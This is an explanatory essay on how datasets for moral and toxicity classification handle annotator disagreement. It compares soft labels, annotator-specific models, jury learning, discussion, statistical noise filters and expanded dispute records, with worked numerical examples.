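The dataset also has a simpler part, where five or more crowd workers chose the less ethical of two actions, such as telling a family to keep a toddler quiet in a library or putting parsley on a roommate's eggs. The table gives the loss in nats on both parts for RoBERTa, a language model from 2019.

| Prediction | Stories | Pairs of actions |
|---|---|---|
| Equal probability for every answer | 1.609 | 0.693 |
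| RoBERTa trained on majority labels | 1.043 | 0.578 |
| RoBERTa trained on soft labels | 1.027 | 0.570 |
| Estimated best possible | 0.735 | 0.495 |

Soft labels helped, but they closed only about 5% of the gap to the best possible score for the stories and 10% for the pairs. Most of the remaining error must have had another cause, and Lourie and colleagues suspect that the models struggled to understand complicated stories. Newer models would probably understand them better, which could make the treatment of disagreement matter more.

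A third kind of training addresses an ambiguity in predictions. If a model gives "wrong" a probability of 50%, the prediction may reflect an even split in people's opinions or uncertainty about what the split is. Lourie and colleagues therefore had the model predict a range of plausible splits. A narrow range around 50% indicates a real controversy, while a wide range indicates uncertainty about the split. This method scored about as well as soft labels and is more useful to a developer, since collecting more labels would help only when the range is wide.

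Even this dataset filters out some dissent. Before letting workers label the pairs, the researchers vetted the workers with MACE, a statistical method that estimates their reliability from how well they agree with each other. Like other screens based on agreement, it can exclude careful dissenters, so the labels show how opinion divides among people who had already agreed fairly well. Reddit readers faced no such test, but they chose to join the forum, so they aren't a random sample of the public.

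### Learning how each annotator judges

The Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus contains 35,108 tweets on seven topics. Twenty-three trained annotators marked whether each tweet expressed or violated any of five moral values: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Most tweets have labels from three or four annotators. The annotators judged what a tweet expresses, not whether its author is right, so they could share the same values and still disagree about a tweet.

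*Learning Moral Diversity* reports on two ways of representing individual annotators in a language model. The simpler version raises or lowers the model's predictions for a tweet according to how readily each annotator uses each label. This adds only 69 numbers to the model, three for each annotator. The larger version gives each annotator a separate set of weights, so the model can learn that someone reacts to particular kinds of content.

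The researchers compared the models by macro F1. For each label, F1 combines how often the model is right when it uses the label with the share of the annotators' uses it finds. Macro F1 averages these scores, so a rare label counts as much as a common one. When the models had to predict individual labels, the score was 62.6 without annotators, 66.8 with the simple adjustment and 72.8 with the larger version. The gain was greatest for purity, from 56.3 to 72.9, and smallest for fairness, from 69.7 to 74.9.

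The model without annotator information was at a disadvantage because it predicted the same label for everyone who read a tweet, so it had to be wrong about at least one of them whenever they disagreed. Even so, the gain shows that a single label per tweet hides stable differences between annotators.

About four of the ten points came from the simple adjustment. When the researchers replaced the learned adjustments with a count of how often each annotator used each label, the model did about as well. Much of the four-point gain may therefore reflect how cautious an annotator is about calling a tweet moral at all. The other six points came from differences between annotators that depend on the tweet, which are more likely to reflect differences in outlook. But groups of annotators had labelled largely separate sets of tweets, so the model may also have learned something about the tweets each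 person received.

The method is also limited in practice because it models 23 particular people, and a developer who wants to know how the public would read a tweet has no reason to think those people are typical.

### Being uncertain about the right items

A model's uncertainty could match the overall amount of disagreement in a dataset but fall on the wrong items. To check for this, Falk and Lapesa (2025), in *Mining the uncertainty patterns of humans and models*, trained RoBERTa on majority labels and on soft labels, then measured how closely its uncertainty followed the annotators' disagreement. They used the Twitter corpus, a similar collection of Reddit posts, and a set of arguments labelled with human values such as honesty.

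| Dataset | F1 on majority labels: trained on majority / soft | Correlation with disagreement: trained on majority / soft |
|---|---|---|
| Human values | 0.639 / 0.634 | 0.155 / 0.253 |
| Reddit posts | 0.730 / 0.712 | 0.291 / 0.407 |
| Tweets | 0.828 / 0.821 | 0.505 / 0.535 |

Training on soft labels made the model's uncertainty more like people's, but the model became slightly worse at predicting the majority label. By one common measure of the distance between two distributions, though, the majority-trained version was slightly closer to the annotators on both moral datasets. That version was a strong baseline because Falk and Lapesa averaged the predictions of five separately trained copies.

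On the Reddit posts, the soft-label model was too uncertain about items on which the annotators agreed. The researchers looked at the 20% of annotators whose labels each model predicted worst. The soft-label model did slightly better for these annotators on two datasets but worse on Reddit (0.620 against 0.665), so training on everyone's labels doesn't guarantee a fairer result for people with unusual views.

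*What Majority Labels Hide* (Bazaid and Zubiaga, 2026) reports a similar trade-off in a new dataset of 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic. Three native speakers of each dialect judged whether the comments were sexist and disagreed on 34% of them. Soft labels brought the fine-tuned models closer to the annotators on most of the disputed comments but usually moved them further away on the unanimous ones. A model that simply became less confident about everything would show the same pattern.

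The models also couldn't reliably pick out which comments people disagreed about. Given a random pair of comments, one disputed and one unanimous, the best model ranked the disputed one as more uncertain 67% of the time, compared with about 60% for a simple method that only counts words and 50% for guessing. Some soft-label models marked far too many comments as disputed; one marked 56% when the true share was 25%. A developer who wants to send only disputed comments to an expert therefore can't yet rely on these models to find them.

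OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and the models fine-tuned on majority labels also made more errors on disputed comments, contradicting the majority on 30–45% of them, compared with 9–23% of the unanimous ones. When three annotators disagree about a comment, one of them contradicts the majority by definition, so a model with an error rate of a third on such comments does no worse than a randomly chosen annotator.

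### The test set decides which method wins

When a developer compares these methods, the choice of what to score them against can determine the result. The table below scores three predictions for the birthday dinner, first against the population's judgments and then against a single label from an expert. Lower numbers are better.

| Model's prediction | Population's judgments | Expert label "wrong" | Expert label "not wrong" |
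|---|---|---|---|
| 70% "wrong" | 0.61 | 0.36 | 1.20 |
| 99% "wrong" | 1.39 | 0.01 | 4.61 |
| 99% "not wrong" | 3.23 | 4.61 | 0.01 |

Each prediction scores best in one column. If the test set contains adjudicated labels, a model does best by confidently predicting the adjudicator's label, regardless of what other people think. A model that predicts the true split of opinion loses points even when the adjudicator agrees with the majority.

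Scoring systems against the full distribution of labels instead of the majority label can change a competition's rankings. Bazaid and Zubiaga describe EXIST 2023, a contest to detect sexism in tweets, each of which had six labels. The organisers scored the systems both ways, and the team that came first on majority labels came 14th to 16th on the full distribution.

On the Twitter corpus, the larger annotator model was best at predicting individual labels, but it scored well below the plain model when the researchers combined its predictions into one label per tweet and tested them against combined labels. They attribute the lower score partly to their method of combining, which required predictions of how all 23 annotators would judge every tweet, including tweets unlike any that some of them had labelled. The result doesn't prove that modelling annotators makes consensus predictions worse,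 but a developer who ran only the second test would have rejected the model that was best at predicting individual labels.

Majority labels can also turn a hard task into an easy one. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier work on toxic comments in which a classifier scored 0.95 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The score dropped to 0.73 when the test properly accounted for people outside the majority.

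A majority-label test can penalise a model for agreeing with a person whose complaint deserves attention. Bazaid and Zubiaga examined 19 misclassified comments that made derogatory generalisations about women but had a majority label of "not sexist". One of the three annotators had labelled 14 of them "sexist". A model that agreed with that annotator was marked wrong, and its score did not record the agreement.

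Fleisig and colleagues note that most research on preserving disagreement still uses majority labels for testing. They suspect the underlying problem is that most systems produce one output, which researchers have few ways to judge except by comparing it with one label.

Adjudicated test sets are still appropriate when a company wants to enforce a written policy and experts settled the disputed items by applying it, because the goal is then to match the experts. Testing against the full distribution of labels has its own bias, since a model scores higher for predicting the crowd's mistakes as well as its opinions. A developer needs to settle the purpose before choosing a test set, because the test set will probably determine which model scores best.

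### What the votes can't show

Keeping all the labels doesn't help much if there are only a few. If a share p of the population chooses "wrong" and n people label the item, the standard error of the measured share is √(p(1 − p)/n). For the birthday dinner, where p is 70%, this is about 0.20 with five labels and 0.05 with a hundred. With five labels, measured shares of 40% and 100% are both fairly common, and the closest possible shares to 70% are 60% and 80%. All five annotators agree 17% of the time, and the soft label then shows no dispute.

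These errors matter less in training because some items' estimates are too high and others too low, so a model that sees thousands of similar items can still learn the right average. They matter much more to anyone who wants to know how people judge one particular act. With 100,000 labels, a dataset can have five labels for each of 20,000 items or a hundred for each of 1,000. The larger set is usually better for training and the smaller one for studying individual disputes.

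Collecting more labels doesn't correct for an unrepresentative pool of raters. Fleisig and colleagues point out that American workers on Mechanical Turk, a large crowdsourcing platform, are younger and more often White than the country's population. In DICES-350, White raters were much less likely than Black raters to judge the lynching remark unsafe, so a thousand labels from White raters alone would give a very precise but wrong estimate of how the whole population judges it.

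Dataset makers can recruit from the groups a decision affects and report each group's split separately, but they need enough labels from every group. D3CODE has 24 labels per comment, with as few as three from each region. If a region splits 70/30 on a comment, a proportion estimated from three labels has a standard error of about 0.26, which is too large to infer the region's view of that comment. Comparisons over many comments are far more reliable.

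Dividing people by one trait at a time can also hide disagreement. Yang, Gallé and Goldfarb-Tarrant, in *There are no solutions, only trade-offs*, found that safety labels vary with combinations of traits, and that common methods of combining labels erase these differences. They suggest using social welfare measures from social choice theory to assess how far a result disadvantages minority groups. The scores for the worst-served fifth of annotators in Falk and Lapesa's study serve a similar purpose.

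Careless labels also look like dissent in a soft label. Suppose one annotator in ten clicks at random. On an act that everybody else calls wrong, the measured split would be about 95/5, suggesting a dissenting minority that doesn't exist. On the birthday dinner, the same carelessness would only move the split from 70/30 to 68/32. Noise therefore distorts the clearest items most, and an expert who corrects those labels would improve the data.

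Difficult wording also causes disagreement. Falk and Lapesa found that features of the text, above all its complexity, accounted for about 18% of the variation in how much annotators disagreed about the tweets, but only 3% for the arguments about human values. Some of what looks like a difference of opinion in a soft label is therefore probably disagreement about what the writer meant. Keeping the labels at least lets researchers try to separate these causes later, which they cannot do if they keep only an adjudicated label or discard the item.

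### From a split to a decision

Suppose 30% of people find a comment threatening. A moderation system must either remove it or leave it up, and the split alone doesn't determine which. The developer also has to decide how bad each mistake would be. If leaving up a threatening comment is three times as bad as removing a harmless one, and each person's judgment counts equally, removal is better whenever more than 25% of people feel threatened:

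threshold = 1 / (1 + 3) = 0.25

The system would then remove this comment, although most people see no threat in it. If removing a harmless comment is as bad as leaving up a threatening one, the threshold is 50%, which is majority voting. Majority voting therefore rests on a moral judgment that the two mistakes are equally bad, and users rarely see anyone defend it. Someone still has to make that judgment when the split is kept, but a developer can change it without collecting new labels.

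Some systems don't have to choose between people who disagree. Fleisig and colleagues give the example of two people who prefer different chatbot responses because one wants a response free of discrimination and the other wants a short one. A short response free of discrimination would satisfy both. Developers could also give each user a model that shares their views, but this raises the question of when that is acceptable, for instance if a user believes misinformation.

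Jury learning is a more direct answer for systems that must give one verdict. Gordon and colleagues argue that a predicted split isn't enough, because a developer needs to know who disagrees as well as how many. Their system makes the developer specify whose judgment counts by choosing the makeup of a jury. A jury of twelve might have six women and six men, or include four people from the group that a comment attacks.

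The system works in several steps:

- It trains a model to predict how each annotator in a dataset would judge a new comment, using the text, the annotator's earlier labels and the groups the annotator belongs to.
- It draws twelve annotators at random who fit the developer's specification and predicts their judgments.
- It combines the twelve predictions, by majority vote for a yes-or-no decision or by averaging for a score.
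- It repeats the draw many times and reports the median jury's verdict, along with how often other juries would have decided differently.

The makeup of the jury can change the verdict on the birthday dinner. Suppose a quarter of annotators are under 30 and 40% of them say "wrong", as do 80% of everyone else, so 70% say it overall. A jury of twelve that mirrors the annotators has three people under 30, and on average 8.4 of its members say "wrong". If nine jurors are under 30, the jury is evenly divided on average. With ten, it leans towards "not wrong". A developer can use jury learning to calculate how much the jury's makeup would have to change before the verdict changed.

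Gordon and colleagues tried the system on 107,620 social media comments, each rated for toxicity by five annotators from a pool of 17,280. They asked 18 moderators of online communities to specify juries. On average, these juries had 2.9 times the dataset's share of non-White people and 31.5 times its share of non-binary people. Using the juries changed the classification of 14% of comments. The system's predictions of individual jurors' ratings were off by an average of 0.62 points on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 1.05 for a standard model that predicts the same rating for every juror.

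The 14% shows that it matters who decides, but not that the new classifications were better. The jurors never see the comment. The system predicts how they would rate it, and an error of 0.62 points is large on a scale where "non-toxic" and "slightly toxic" are one point apart. Drawing many juries protects against mistakes about a few people, but not against a mistake the model makes about nearly everyone. Unlike real jurors, these jurors can't hear each other's reasons, and a developer can't seat people who aren't in the dataset.

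Whoever specifies the jury holds much of the power that an adjudicator would have had. Gordon and colleagues describe how a site's owner could share that power by letting community members test different juries and agree on one. This is better than a silent override because the choice is written down where others can object to it. A company could specify a jury made up only of its own specialists, provided they had labelled enough comments, but it would have to state openly that it had excluded everyone else.

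## Separating mistakes from moral disagreement

Keeping every label in a dataset preserves the annotators' mistakes along with their moral views, while replacing the labels with one expert verdict removes both. Dataset makers can also try to correct the mistakes and keep the moral disagreement, but they first need a way to tell the two apart.

### Measuring uncertainty and disagreement separately

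Chen and Zhang (2023), in *Judgment Sieve*, ask annotators for a range instead of a single rating. For example, an annotator rating a comment's toxicity marks the lowest and highest ratings they would accept. A wide range means the annotator is unsure. Narrow ranges that lie far apart mean the annotators are fairly sure but disagree.

Each item gets an ambiguity score and a disagreement score. Ambiguity is the average width of the annotators' ranges. Disagreement depends on overlap, the share of one annotator's range that another's covers. Wide ranges overlap more by chance, so the researchers calculate disagreement by subtracting the observed overlap from the overlap expected for ranges of that width.

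Suppose two people rate the birthday dinner from 0 (fine) to 1 (very wrong):

| Their ranges | Ambiguity | Overlap | Expected overlap | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1–0.3 and 0.6–0.8 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.2–0.8 and 0.3–0.9 | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.60 | −0.23 |

If ambiguity is high, the dataset makers add context, such as the message a comment replied to. If disagreement is high, a new group of workers discusses the item and writes a guideline, which the makers add to the instructions for all items. If both are high, the makers add context first, because earlier research found that discussion can fail without it.

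Chen and Zhang tested both remedies on two tasks, in which crowd workers rated 50 word pairs for similarity and 50 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages for toxicity.

| | Word pairs | Comments |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in ambiguity after adding context (most ambiguous 10% of items) | 21.4% | 25.7% |
| Fall in disagreement after adding guidelines (most disputed 10%) | 22.2% | 11.2% |

Each figure rests on only five items. Extreme scores also tend to become less extreme when new people rate the same items, so some of the fall would probably have happened anyway. This probably doesn't explain the whole fall, because the other remedy produced no significant fall on the same items.

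The benefit was less clear across all 50 items. In a simulation that gave each of the worst items its matching remedy, average ambiguity and disagreement both fell, but not significantly. Adding context to every comment reduced ambiguity but raised disagreement by 3.5%. The increase could be due to chance, though Chen and Zhang suggest that context may have revealed differences over what counts as toxic.

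Adding context is the more useful remedy for moral data because it can clarify an item without telling annotators what to think. Discussion produced rules such as "Statements about policies not people are not considered toxic," which were then applied by workers who had not taken part in the discussions. The 11.2% fall therefore reflects how these workers rated comments under the new rules, and doesn't show whether discussion changed anyone's mind. Dataset makers who want to preserve moral disagreement could add context and collect new ratings without using discussion to set rules.

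The disagreement and ambiguity scores still don't separate mistakes from moral views. Someone who mistakenly thinks the narrator of the birthday-dinner item was ill may give a narrow range near "fine", which raises the disagreement score. Someone who understands the item but finds the lie borderline may give a wide range, which raises the ambiguity score.

### Which disputes discussion settles

Discussion can correct mistakes when a question has a known answer. *Understanding and Addressing Uncertainty of the Crowd* (Chen, 2023) describes Cicero, an earlier system for resolving disagreement through discussion. Cicero pairs two crowd workers who gave different answers and lets them argue in a chat window.

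Chen, Bragg and colleagues (2018) tested *Cicero*, a system in which crowd workers discuss their disagreements, on two tasks. In one, workers decided whether a sentence showed that a person had lived in a place. The official rules allow readers to infer that a national official lives in the country, but not that a city official lives in the city. Discussion raised workers' average accuracy by 16.7 percentage points, compared with 6.8 points when workers only read an opposing argument and reconsidered. In the other task, a word puzzle, accuracy rose from 66.7% to 98.8%, although only 12 workers took part.

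Neither task has a close moral counterpart. The researchers could measure accuracy because official rules determined the answers to the first task and expert testers had confirmed the answers to the second. If two people discuss the birthday dinner and both end up choosing "wrong", there is no answer key to check whether either has become more accurate.

In *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement* (2018), Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues used a similar task about people and places, and a more subjective one in which workers judged whether product reviews were sarcastic. They put workers in groups of three with one dissenter, though some groups lost a member. After two rounds of discussion, each person privately chose one of the two original labels or "irresolvable". The researchers counted a dispute as settled only if everyone in the group chose the same original label.

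The paper doesn't give the share of disputes that discussion settled, but we can estimate a rough minimum from one of its statistical tests. The test covered 136 groups that began with a two-to-one split. Its result implies that either 63 or 73 of them agreed on the original majority's label, so discussion settled at least 46% of these disputes. Any groups that agreed on the dissenter's label would raise that share.

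Groups were less likely to agree when their members attributed the dispute to personal taste, an unclear definition or contradictory evidence in the text. If everyone in a group cited personal taste, the odds of agreement were about a ninth of those in an otherwise similar group where nobody did. The corresponding figure was about a quarter for an unclear definition or contradictory evidence.

These figures don't prove that subjective disputes are harder to settle, because workers named the cause after the discussion, and a group that failed to agree might have called the case subjective for that reason. Disputes about sarcasm were also no less likely to end in agreement than disputes about where people had lived, so agreement is poor evidence that a question had one correct answer.

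### Persuasion, new information or pressure

People can change a label because they noticed something they had missed, because an argument convinced them, or because they wanted to end the dispute. Chen and colleagues read the chat transcripts and classified the reasons for each change:

| Reason for changing an answer | People and places | Word puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Learned about the task's rules | 18% | 17% |
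| Agreed on what something in the question meant | 3% | 28% |
| Was convinced by an argument | 79% | 55% |

A transcript can show which argument came before a worker changed an answer, but not whether the argument convinced them. A worker who writes "You're right" may mean it or may just want to finish quickly. The higher accuracy on these tasks suggests that many changes were improvements, but moral disputes don't allow that inference.

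Schaekermann and colleagues tried to reduce pressure to conform by using pseudonyms and private final labels. They also concluded that their procedure discouraged groupthink, because groups that started out split two to one were about as likely to adopt the majority's label as not. But the groups that didn't adopt it include both those that sided with the dissenter and those that stayed divided. If 50% of groups adopted the majority's label, 40% stayed divided and 10% sided with the dissenter, then five-sixths of the groups that reached agreement would have chosen the majority's label.

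Payment may also have encouraged agreement. Workers could earn an extra 50 cents per dispute if everyone in the group chose the correct answer, so one dissenter would lose the bonus for the whole group. The correct answer could be "irresolvable".

A later test could help separate the three explanations. Suppose an annotator switches to "wrong" after discussing the birthday dinner. A week later, the annotator privately judges the same item and a similar lie told to avoid a colleague's leaving party. Someone who had misread the first item should keep the new label, but needn't judge the second lie differently from before. Someone convinced by an argument against convenient lies should call both wrong. Someone who gave in to pressure may go back to "not wrong". Annotators who fear losing work may keep giving the expected answer, so dataset makers would need to promise that the second answers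 won't affect pay.

### Why removing labels improves the score

Statistical filters take much less effort than discussion because they need no further contact with the annotators. In *Noise Audits Improve Moral Foundation Classification*, Mokhberian, Hopp and colleagues (2022) tested two filters on three datasets of moral language, including the Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus.

The first filter uses entropy, which is zero if all annotators choose the same label and rises as their labels become more evenly divided. It removes the items with the highest entropy. The second removes individual labels that look out of place among similar texts. A language model represents each text as a point, and the filter compares two average distances:

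silhouette = (b − a) / the larger of a and b

Here a is the average distance to texts with the same label, and b is the average distance to texts with the closest other label. A low score means the text is more similar to texts with a different label than to texts with its own.

The researchers then trained a model to predict the majority label. Removing labels with low silhouette scores improved its results on all three datasets, while removing high-entropy items clearly helped only on the tweets. Removing data at random didn't help, so the gains did not come simply from having less data.

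But the researchers filtered the data before dividing it into training and test sets, so they also removed difficult cases from the test. A model can then score higher without getting better. In the earlier example, 1,000 items each divide people 70/30, with 70% answering "wrong". If three annotators label each item, the majority label is "wrong" for 784 items, so a model that always answers "wrong" scores 78%. Removing every item on which the three disagree leaves 370 items, of which 343 have the label "wrong". The same model now scores 93%, although none of the removed labels had to be a mistake.

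The silhouette filter can also remove labels that reflect a minority moral view. In a dataset where most "not wrong" labels belong to harmless acts such as watering plants, a "not wrong" label on a small lie looks out of place. The annotator may have misread the item or may believe that small lies are harmless. The filter can't distinguish these cases because it measures only how unusual the label is for that kind of text.

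One high-entropy tweet in Mokhberian and colleagues' paper welcomes the arrest of six police officers after the death of Freddie Gray. They say that its labels depend on whether annotators support the police. They give another tweet, "no justice, no peace", as an example of wrong or confused labels. A filter based on entropy alone would treat both tweets as noise.

A fairer test would score models trained on filtered and unfiltered data against the same unfiltered test set. Even then, a higher score would show only that the filter helped the model predict majority labels. To find out whether the removed labels were mistakes, researchers would have to reread a sample and ask the annotators about them. Mokhberian and colleagues warn that filters could remove labels from particular groups, and suggest prioritizing labels from minorities.

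### Checking a factual dispute

In factual disputes, labels can be checked against something firmer than statistical patterns. In *Beyond Majority Vote*, Cecil and Freedman (2026) looked for factual errors in chatbot answers to medical questions. Annotators checked each section of an answer, and OpenAI's GPT-5 checked it separately. The researchers then selected 834 sections, nearly all because the annotators had disagreed with each other or with GPT-5.

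Medical experts reviewed every selected section using their training and judgment. Fact-checkers reviewed the same sections against published sources and had to find evidence for their decisions. Both groups saw comments from the annotators and GPT-5 before giving their final labels.

| | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Two medical experts | 81% |
| Two fact-checkers | 67% |
| A medical expert and a fact-checker | 73% |

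These percentages overstate the agreement, because most of the selected sections contained errors, which makes chance agreement high. The chance-corrected agreement between experts and fact-checkers (xRR) was only 0.18. When the two groups disagreed, the experts were more often the ones who found an error. Cecil and Freedman acknowledge that their study can't separate simple slips from true disagreement, so telling the two apart is a problem even for factual questions.

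A philosopher can use training and judgment to review a moral item, much as a medical expert reviews a medical one, but the check against published sources has no moral equivalent. If a fact-checker cites a study showing that a dose is dangerous, other people can read the study and compare it with the chatbot's claim. If a philosopher cites Kant on lying, other people can confirm what Kant thought, but the citation doesn't show that skipping the birthday dinner was wrong.

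Adjudicators can still check parts of a moral dispute. The item's text shows whether the narrator was ill, and a written policy may show whether the project counts small lies as wrong. Dataset makers could therefore have one person check the facts and the policy, have another give a moral verdict, and publish both results.

The medical study also shows why dataset makers should check some unanimous labels. Individual annotators found only about a fifth of the errors in the final reference labels. A review limited to sections where annotators disagreed would have missed the 389 sections where only GPT-5 suspected an error.

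### From one extra field to a full record

A dataset can preserve some information about disputes with a single extra field. Passos, Miranda and Cavalcanti (2026) had three non-specialists judge whether texts in *MISO-BR*, a set of 896 social media texts in Brazilian Portuguese, were misogynistic. The three agreed unanimously on 687 of the 816 texts in the agreement analysis, and the majority decided the other 129. The published dataset marks each label as "unanimous" or "majority".

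The annotators split two to one on "Que mulher besta!!" (roughly, "What a stupid woman!!"). The dataset's makers think a reasonable person could defend either reading, depending on whether the insult is about her being a woman. With three annotators and two final labels, users can tell that any text marked "majority" split two to one. They can also leave out disputed texts or test a model on them separately. Passos and colleagues expect that keeping only unanimous texts would have raised every model's score but taught the models less, which fits the criticism of the noise audit.

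The field doesn't record who dissented or why. The annotators were two men and a woman, and the published fields don't show whether the men often outvoted her. The dataset also has no expert label, so it can't show what expert adjudication would have changed.

A fuller record would contain that information. In an invented example, five annotators judge the birthday-dinner item, and the dataset's makers then ask each of them whether the narrator was really ill.

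| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| First labels | A and B: wrong; C, D and E: not wrong |
| First majority | Not wrong, 3–2 |
| "Was the narrator ill?" | C and D: yes; A, B and E: no |
| Cause of the dispute | C and D: misread the item, as both confirm; E: moral view ("It didn't hurt anyone") |
| Labels after correction | A, B, C and D: wrong; E: not wrong |
| Expert label | Wrong |
| Rule relied on | Lying to a friend for one's own convenience is wrong |
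| Majority overridden? | First majority: yes; corrected majority: no |

The makers must ask C and D to label the item again instead of changing their labels, because either might reply that skipping the dinner was fine even though the narrator wasn't ill. They should also ask E whether "not wrong" means "not seriously wrong", since E would then disagree about what the label means rather than about the act.

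After the correction, the share of annotators who call the act wrong rises from 40% to 80%, and E still dissents. Developers can use the corrected labels to predict opinion or the expert label to enforce the expert's rule. The last field also prevents a misleading override rate, since the expert overrode the first majority only because two annotators had misread the item.

Recording the rule lets a user who rejects it find every label that depends on it. If no short rule covers the case, the expert could cite similar decisions instead. Chen describes a method in which people support a judgment by choosing earlier cases that resemble the new one and others that differ from it. Their judgments were more consistent than those made without earlier cases.

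### Cost, and who decides what counts as a mistake

A full record costs more, mainly if it involves discussion. In Chen and Zhang's toxicity experiment, five ratings of a comment cost $3.50 in basic pay, and the discussion sessions cost $8 per comment. Short questions are much cheaper. In the earlier example of 100 divided items and 900 easy ones, three annotators disagree on about 116 items. Asking each annotator two questions about each of these items would produce 696 answers, which would take about three hours at 15 seconds per answer.

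Dataset makers who can't do this for every disputed item could ask about a random sample. The sample would show roughly how many disputes come from mistakes, although it wouldn't identify the mistakes in the rest of the dataset.

A more basic objection is that deciding what counts as a mistake can itself be a moral judgment. Suppose E says the narrator wasn't lying, just being tactful. An expert might record this as a misunderstanding of the word "lie". But E may know the statement was false and think a polite excuse between friends doesn't deserve such a harsh word. The expert would then be removing a moral view without arguing against it.

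The objection is right about cases like this one, but some classifications are less doubtful. An annotator who thinks the narrator was ill has misread the item, whatever their moral views. Dataset makers can limit the expert's influence by counting a label as a mistake only if the text clearly contradicts the annotator's reading or the annotator agrees that the label was a mistake. In unclear cases, two people could classify the cause of the disagreement separately and publish both answers.

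Dataset makers also have to decide what to do when the cause of a disagreement remains unclear. If the dataset is meant to record moral opinion, it is usually better to keep the label, because users can still filter it out. If the dataset is used to enforce a policy, the makers may reasonably let an expert decide, but they should keep the original label and record the cause as "unclear".
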